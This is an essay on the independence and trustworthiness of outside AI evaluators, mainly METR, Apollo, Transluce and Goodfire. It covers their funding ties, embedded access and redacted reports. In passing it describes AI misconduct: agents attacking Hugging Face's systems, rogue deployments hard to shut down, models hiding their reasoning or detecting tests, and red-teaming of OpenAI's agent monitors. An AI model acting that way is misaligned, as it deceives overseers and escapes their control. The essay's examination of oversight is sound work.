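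METR refuses money from AI companies and from employees of the leading ones, but its rules allow donations from people who have invested in those companies. METR thanks Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among many others, for their support. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn, the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as lead investor, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, as a participant. Some of METR's support therefore comes from people who have had a financial stake in Anthropic. Tallinn has also spent years funding work on the dangers of AI, so it isn't obvious which findings he would prefer.

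The best-known dispute over developer funding involved the research group Epoch AI. In November 2024 it published FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, most of which it kept secret so that models couldn't learn the answers. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch revealed only then, in a revised version of its paper, that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, which some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known.

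In January 2025, after public criticism, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted this had been a mistake. Epoch's contract had stopped it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. OpenAI also had many of the problems and their solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train on them. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

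When Epoch tested the public version of o3 on FrontierMath in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. Epoch was willing to publish this figure even though it was far below the one from its funder, OpenAI. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because its own test used a more powerful setup and a different set of problems. The worst part of the affair was the secrecy, because for about six weeks people reading about FrontierMath had no reason to ask whether a developer had paid for it.

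### Free tokens and permission to test

METR uses "significant free tokens" from developers for evaluations, research and engineering. A token is a unit of text, often shorter than a word, and developers charge business customers by the token. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the main thing these companies sell. Gyges believes METR's free tokens are worth millions of dollars and argues that an evaluator that accepts them is not financially independent.

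Some of the support that developers give evaluators seems harmless, like a car maker lending a car for a crash test. But tokens for METR's general research and engineering are more like a gift, because they help METR with more than the test. If developers stopped supplying them, METR would have to find the money elsewhere or do less work.

Permission to test matters more than tokens, because no donor can supply it. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. An embedded evaluator probably cannot be fully independent operationally, because it works with the developer's systems and staff and can do so only while the developer allows it. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good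 Evaluators* (2026) that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, after which OpenAI can decide whether to have them back.

Access also limits what an evaluator's staff can say. Under METR's confidentiality policy, staff refer to unreleased models by animal codenames and comment on developers using only public information. They may say, for example, that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. Outside official statements, they should avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no company's models can come close to doing a certain task. Developers would be unlikely to share secrets without such rules, but the rules leave the outsiders who know most about an unreleased model among the least free to discuss it.

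### Careers and friendships

People move between developers and evaluators fairly often. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. Page Hedley, who runs an evaluation group called Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off, and recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

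AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models. They have a point, but moves from evaluators to developers are more worrying, which is why financial auditors face a cooling-off period before some jobs with clients. Gyges describes METR's staff as drawing "non-profit salaries", which would make a job at a developer more tempting, but METR says on its *Careers* page that its base salaries are competitive with those at the top AI companies. However, developers also give their staff shares, which can be worth far more than base salaries.

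Personal ties are harder to regulate than jobs. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is married to Christiano. A METR spokesperson told Axios that Christiano joined OpenAI's board after the investigation had ended. That is a reasonable answer about the investigation, but OpenAI has since chosen METR for further assessments, and the marriage is a potential conflict of interest if the same investigator works on them.

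Evaluators also have ties to one another. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce, and OpenAI has chosen both groups to assess it. If both reach a reassuring conclusion, readers should ask how independently they reached it before counting it as two pieces of evidence.

### A rival's stake in the evaluator

Goodfire is a startup that builds tools for studying what happens inside AI models. In November 2026 OpenAI signed it up as an outside assessor, alongside METR, Apollo and Transluce. But one of Goodfire's investors is Anthropic, a close competitor of OpenAI. Anthropic took part in the $50 million funding round described in Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Menlo Ventures, the venture capital firm that led the round, says in *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret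 How AI Models Think* that it was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company.

OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with the startup several times that summer, while his staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned the offer down.

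Goodfire therefore has ties that could bias it for or against OpenAI. An investor in a rival company might gain from bad news about OpenAI, while the hope of a sale or more work from OpenAI would give Goodfire a reason to please it. These pressures don't necessarily cancel out.

How much this matters depends on what people use Goodfire's work for. Its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, who want to find and fix faults in training, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI knows about Goodfire's investors and can check the findings against its own data, so it can judge how far to trust them. A member of the public who hears that four independent assessors are inside OpenAI has much less information, and could easily mistake a contractor for an auditor.

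### What METR disclosed about its May 2026 report

The fullest account of how such ties affect an evaluation comes from METR, itself an evaluator. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot assessment of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March the companies' agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down. METR expected this limit to become substantially harder to rely on within months.

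METR said each company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the release of non-public information about itself. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. The option could have affected the report even if no company used it, because METR knew that a company it upset could leave without public embarrassment.

Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgment it called subjective. It did not tell readers when some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed. METR set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions.

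METR said it had sometimes held back unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety or capabilities.

METR listed leaving out weak and marginal claims among the effects of its need for strong working relationships with companies. Such cuts are good editing if flattering claims have to pass the same test. But if an evaluator drops weak criticisms and keeps equally weak compliments, its report will be biased towards the developer even if every sentence in it is true. The lack of comparisons between companies has a similar effect, because a finding about four companies together does little damage to any one of them and doesn't help a customer choose between them.

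METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite all this. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the companies had no right to approve the final report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response, to correct details or add information. METR called the pilot an excellent step forward but acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability". It wants future assessments to have clearer disclosure standards.

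The disclosure makes METR's honesty more credible, since no one forced it to publish these details, but it doesn't show whether the conclusions are right. The compromises METR describes probably didn't change its main finding, because that finding was unwelcome and the concessions mostly concerned supporting detail. Omissions from the report are less informative. If it doesn't mention a weakness at a particular company, the weakness may not exist, or METR may have chosen not to press the issue.

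In early 2026, an evaluator probably needed its relationship with an AI company more than the company needed the evaluation, as one reader commented under METR's post. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly promised to work with outside evaluators, and a well-known evaluator would embarrass them by quitting in protest. METR's terms have also improved. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

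### The critics' case

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give evaluators such as METR ongoing access, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replied that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't ask them to leave, whereas Anthropic decides what METR can see and for how long.

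Gyges also thinks METR is too small. METR tells the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges doubts that more than a tiny fraction of METR's staff work directly on evaluating models. The figure of 35 is about right, but METR's website lists 27 technical staff, so "a tiny fraction" is probably an exaggeration. Even so, a team of that size can examine only selected parts of what Anthropic does.

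Gyges's most serious objection concerns personal ties. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside, and Gyges suspects that METR would fail such a test. The SEC's general test would also raise the question, because it is based on whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would consider the accountant impartial. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. METR could do this without giving up any access.

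Gyges's argument about METR's donors is weaker. It starts with Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy. Gyges says that Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and that its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's 2021 announcement lists one of those funders, Dustin Moskovitz, among the investors. Gyges then says that METR received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but admits to having no proof. METR's list of donors names neither RAND nor Coefficient, but the list is incomplete.

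*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues more broadly that money and staff connect AI companies to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR and Transluce. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors had funded those companies' inspectors, and doubts that passing the money through a charity removes its influence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) adds that the Forum's independence standard can't stop evaluators' hope of future access from shaping their evaluations.

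The oil comparison is a good way to test how the arrangement looks, but it leaves out the donors' motives. Oil investors would rarely fund research into whether oil might destroy humanity, whereas several of these donors have long funded research into whether AI might. But Bak-Coleman's argument is about whether the public can be expected to trust the arrangement, and appearances affect that whatever anyone's motives are.

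### METR's defence

METR can reply that it takes no payment from the companies it judges and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. Under the policy, staff are asked to imagine publishing the full details of any conflict and to consider whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. The test is demanding, but METR applies it to itself, and Bak-Coleman argues that the whole field fails it.

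METR has also denied playing the role that Gyges attacks. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that it had only tried out informal evaluation procedures with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, did not yet have formal arrangements for access, and had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. Its role has grown since then, but Amodei, not METR, made the comparison with bank supervisors.

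The best evidence that METR does not only want to please developers is that it has published unfavourable findings about them. In October 2026 one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found "a number of novel vulnerabilities", according to METR's *Updates*. In November, METR said that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

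METR still agreed with Anthropic on the main point, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but this agreement alone can't show whether METR is a captured evaluator or an honest one. A captured evaluator might criticise the methods yet accept the conclusion, and an honest evaluator would also agree if the risk really was low.

### The charge of a shared outlook

Politicians and officials have also objected to evaluators' ties to other groups. Axios reported in September 2026 that critics had singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for their close ties to effective altruism. Members of this movement try to work out how to do the most good, and many worry that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Some White House officials and AI executives also consider the existing safety groups too close to the top AI companies.

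These two complaints predict opposite errors, one understating the danger and the other overstating it. Anyone who makes both needs to explain which error to expect in a given report. One possible explanation is that an evaluator might go easy on a company it sees as an ally in the movement and be harsher on the others. Readers could look for that pattern if evaluators openly compared companies, but METR avoided doing so in its May report.

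A shared outlook also affects what evaluators look for. People who worry mainly about losing control of AI will probably study that before they study whether a sepsis alert works in a rural hospital. Their results may be accurate and still leave out risks that matter more to someone else. Adding evaluators with different concerns would help more than replacing the existing ones.

### How much evidence of bias there is

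There is strong evidence that AI evaluators have ties to the developers they judge. Much of it comes from the evaluators and developers themselves, who have reported METR's free tokens, shared offices and need for good relationships, and Anthropic's investment in Goodfire. The claim about the RAND money is less certain, but the conclusion that these ties exist doesn't depend on it.

There is much less evidence that these ties have distorted results. METR's account of its May report comes closest. It shows that relationships affected which redactions METR contested and how it designed the process, but not that any conclusion was wrong. In the FrontierMath case, Epoch hid its funding but later published a score that its funder can't have liked.

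Outsiders have also checked METR's well-known estimates of models' "time horizons", meaning the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the estimates to allow for uncertainty about the human times. The rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis included people's failed attempts. METR may therefore have underestimated what models can do, but this doesn't clearly favour developers, because a longer time horizon makes a model look both more useful and more dangerous.

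Listing evaluators' ties to a developer can't reveal whether their findings are slanted. The Gujarat researchers found a slant because they could measure the pollution again. The closest equivalent in AI would be to have several evaluators, some with close ties to a developer and some with none, answer the same question about the same model without seeing one another's work. OpenAI's four assessors won't provide that comparison, because OpenAI has given each a different job.

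## How much must be taken on trust when the evidence is confidential?

An evaluator working inside an AI developer can see evidence that outsiders can't, so its verdict is better informed. But the developer usually has a say in what the evaluator may publish, which makes the verdict harder for the public to check.

### Why evaluators moved inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three problems with this. First, a model can do serious harm while only the company's own staff are using it, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Second, the danger also depends on the company's precautions, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent, and testing the model alone won't reveal gaps in them. Third,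 the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo argues that testing finished models could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Apollo was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this idea, so it stood to gain. But its reasons are easy to follow, and readers can accept them without trusting Apollo.

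Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposal was meant to solve the same problems. In the passage Gyges quotes, every leading developer would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down AI development. Such a promise is hard to check from outside because a company could stop releasing stronger models but keep training them. Amodei committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for other companies.

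Six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way of paying for them, so for now evaluators have to negotiate their own terms.

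### What the evaluators agreed to

Anthropic was the first to let a team in. In October, six METR employees started working in its offices, using company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four evaluators. Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can decide what to look for within the agreed limits. Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation. Goodfire's work on the inside of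 models is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The table compares three of these arrangements. The details of METR's terms at Anthropic come from *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes Anthropic's announcement. The details for Apollo come from its own statements, which Mowshowitz reproduces, and those for Transluce come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

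| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the developer can ask to remove | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
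| What the evaluator can say about it | Whether it thinks the redactions are justified | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Anthropic's categories of confidential information include customer data, communications with its lawyers and details of how it designs its models. Anthropic gave up any right to block a METR report, and OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

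Neither METR nor Transluce takes payment for this work, though OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and supplies equipment and desks. OpenAI must also approve each member of the Transluce team, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. That is reasonable for people who will handle trade secrets, but a developer could use this power to keep out a tough critic. Transluce has promised to publish which of its requests for access OpenAI refuses. It would also be useful to know whether OpenAI turned down any of Transluce's staff.

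The rules on talking to employees differ more. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. At OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could look for records of the gap or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers that it had asked for confirmation and not received it, and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and faulty memories, but it may also keep a true account from the public if there are no records to support it.

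More importantly, Transluce agreed not to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will examine at least one. If Apollo is right that some of the worst dangers arise before release, the public report will leave out the models that most need outside scrutiny. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than OpenAI's executives will read them. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

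All three evaluators can tell readers something about what is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the arrangement. Readers still can't check the missing evidence, but they can be more cautious if they know that a conclusion depends on it. Without the right to disclose omissions, a heavily redacted report could look the same as one from which nothing was removed.

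### Is this what Altman promised?

In September, after Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the pilots fall far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

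OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list. The person who leads this work at OpenAI said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right about Altman's promise. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but points out that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and did not mention Altman's. Companies agreed in that accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators, which is a much easier pledge to satisfy.

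METR doesn't need to read Slack to search the records of one training run for misbehaviour. Slack and informal conversations are more useful for finding problems that nobody thought to put in the agreement. Von Arx said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An evaluator with narrow access may answer its question well without learning that it should have asked another. Transluce expects a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, which will show whether OpenAI meant the pilots as a first step.

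### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 is the most detailed example so far of what an evaluator can do with deep access, and of how much it may have to leave out. METR wanted to know how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If AI systems become good enough at building their successors, progress could outpace the work of making them safe.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

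METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate was highly uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the rate were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that these scores have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. To explain this lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their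 models more closely to the benchmarks.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps about 80%. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic is working at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would be working at about 1.2 times the old pace without that contribution. METR called the 80% estimate substantially uncertain too, and thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

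Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, and did so heavily. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the missing material includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said the public would have to rely on its judgment more than it considered ideal.

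Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. The public therefore has to trust METR's interpretation as well as its account of what it saw.

### What a reader can and can't check

Readers can follow METR's reasoning about the benchmark scores, see how the estimate changes with different assumptions, and compare it with the progress of public models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and had otherwise continued at its old pace. Scores from Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. But outsiders can't retest those models, so this part of the case depends on Anthropic's figures.

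Readers also can't tell whether the redacted evidence supports METR's view of the risk, whether METR overlooked a better explanation, or whether the people it interviewed were typical. They do know which conclusions would suit Anthropic, and have to take more on trust when METR reaches one. They therefore need more trust to accept METR's agreement that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low than its finding that one of the company's own warning thresholds had plausibly been crossed. It is less clear whether the estimate of the speed-up suits Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Investors might welcome rapid progress, but the same finding could alarm regulators, and Amodei had just called for the industry to slow down.

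METR's access let it correct a misleading impression. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

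The public version described a figure of 1.97 as "less than two", which is accurate but doesn't tell readers how close the figure was to two. METR suggested that "roughly two", also accurate, would have been more informative. METR could point this out without revealing how Anthropic does its research. The episode is also a good reason not to treat a developer's summary as a substitute for the evidence, even if every word in it is accurate.

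Redactions mattered much less in METR's earlier reports. In its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, METR considered what the redactions covered, whether Anthropic had good reasons for them and balanced those reasons fairly against the public's interest, and whether the missing material affected any disagreement between METR and Anthropic. It found the redactions small and justified. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR assessed five redactions one by one. In its May 2026 report on four companies, METR said that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. It could not say that in November, probably in part because it had seen more sensitive material. If so, deeper access will keep producing conclusions that are better founded but harder to check.

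A report with no redactions can still rest on hidden evidence, so the number of redactions is a poor guide to how much is missing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers a February report by Anthropic that had no specific redactions for METR to judge but relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used Anthropic's models. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

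The right to redact "any non-public information" was broader than the one Anthropic agreed to in October for its embedded METR team. The new categories of redactable information should let METR publish more, but how much more depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets them, because much of the evidence about research speed also reveals something about how a company designs and trains its models. METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has redacted too much.

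### Taking the developer's word

The evaluator may have to take things on trust too. For the 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. Two of them were that Anthropic hadn't trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability, and that it hadn't withheld any other information researchers would consider essential. Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish the answers.

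METR tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model.

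At least one of the answers Anthropic gave METR turned out to be doubtful. Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, and evaluators read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to hide its reasoning instead of changing its behaviour. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

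METR acknowledged that its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review, so it had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith. The corrected answer suggests that Anthropic was, since a company trying to deceive METR would be unlikely to report evidence against its own earlier statement. But an answer given in good faith can still be wrong, as the first one was, and without METR's question the mistake might have gone into the final report.

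By November 2026 METR had much more evidence, including internal data and about fifteen interviews, but it still depended on Anthropic to supply complete data. An employee who knows that something is missing and is willing to say so can be the evaluator's best protection.

A dispute at OpenAI could make employees less willing to talk to evaluators. In October 2026, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had dismissed researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with METR. Developers have good reason to enforce confidentiality, because they would probably let in fewer evaluators if any employee could hand over anything. But even if OpenAI was entirely within its rights, other staff may learn that talking to an evaluator can get them fired. OpenAI's list of approved employees gives some protection to the people on it, who know they have permission to talk, but an employee who isn't on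 the list and has noticed something worrying now has more reason to keep quiet.

### Should outsiders be able to judge for themselves?

Anthropic and Ajeya Cotra disagree about how much the public should have to take on trust. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information would help people misuse its models, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic would therefore show this information to evaluators, who would publish what evidence they can along with reasoned conclusions. It wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does.

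Cotra argues for evidence transparency, which means publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind a conclusion. Readers will usually have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying about what it found, but Cotra doesn't think they should also have to trust its judgment on difficult scientific questions. Cotra published this as a personal view, not METR's, in September, before METR's assessment of Anthropic came out.

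When evidence is confidential, readers must trust the evaluator's interpretation of it as well as the evaluator's honesty. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that an evaluator is honest, and thinks an honest evaluator would have a 70% chance of interpreting the ambiguous evidence correctly. If the evidence is secret, the reader can be only about 67% sure that the conclusion rests on an honest and correct interpretation (0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 0.67). If the evaluator publishes the evidence, the reader still depends on its honesty, but other scientists can check the interpretation for mistakes.

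For a routine test with an agreed method, the second figure might be close to 100%, and the reader would lose little from secrecy. Cotra's argument depends on the science being immature. The field lacks settled methods, and developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to spend less effort checking such claims and more on producing new evidence, as scientists do.

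Cotra expects three benefits from publishing the evidence. First, developers could copy one another's safety methods. They now learn about these mainly from public reports, which tend to lack the necessary detail, and attempts to share information privately have run into social and legal difficulties. Second, scientists outside the industry could help to set standards, and they would gain less than developers' employees from moving fast. Third, readers could tell which evaluators were good, so a developer would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

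A hospital manager who can't interpret data on reinforcement learning can still benefit from its publication, because more experts can then criticize it. The manager will be just as dependent on experts, as Hardwig's argument for deferring to them suggests, but no longer only on the handful of people whom the developer let in. Rival evaluators and university researchers, who might want to prove METR wrong, can also check the evidence.

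Anthropic's best reply is that publication can cause the harm that safety research is supposed to prevent. Cotra fears that self-improving AI systems could suddenly become powerful enough to overthrow governments. An article that explained in detail how Anthropic had doubled its rate of progress might help every other developer do the same. Strict publication rules could also backfire, because a developer that expected its secrets to be published would show evaluators less. METR would then have had little to redact in November, but it would also have learned less.

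Anthropic's public-spirited reason for secrecy coincides awkwardly with its commercial interest. Publishing information that would speed up a competitor is dangerous if Anthropic is right about the risks, but withholding it benefits Anthropic either way. Outsiders can't tell from the redactions which reason was behind them. METR saw the original text and can judge this much better, so its freedom to comment on the redactions matters more than it might seem.

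The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property and may lack the time to publish everything. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the incident about as well as its authors can. Anthropic publishes some figures about its own work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides up its computing power. Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to monitor these figures. Readers would then have numbers to follow over time and evaluators to vouch for them, though they still couldn't repeat the measurements.

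How much a developer should publish depends on the kind of evidence. A record of how often its monitoring missed misbehaviour would help other companies fix the same weakness, but would do little to help them build stronger models. Once the developer has closed the gaps, it has no good reason to keep most of that record secret. Anthropic's case for secrecy is strongest for descriptions of the techniques that made its research faster, because a competitor could use even an outline of them.

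Cotra's case is strongest when evidence is hard to interpret, as it was in the November assessment. That evidence was also useful to competitors, so publishing it and relying on METR's reading alone both have drawbacks. More people could examine it in confidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report, and a second evaluator could study the same material without seeing METR's conclusions. The public would still not see the evidence but would no longer depend on one group's interpretation of it.

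## What arrangements would make an evaluator worth trusting?

Evaluators can fail the public in several ways, and each proposed reform addresses only some of them. For example, banning evaluators from owning a developer's shares won't fix a test that is too easy, and a harder test helps little if the developer can keep the result out of the report.

### Ties that readers don't know about

According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which published a standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, in December 2025.

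AEF-1, as Adan and colleagues summarise it, sets minimum conditions. Evaluators need to be able to put their own questions to the model and, ideally, to study its inner workings. They also need enough computing power and time, and control over what they test, how they test it and how they present the results. The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. Evaluators must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose relevant conflicts, and staff must step aside if they or their immediate family directly own shares in the developer.

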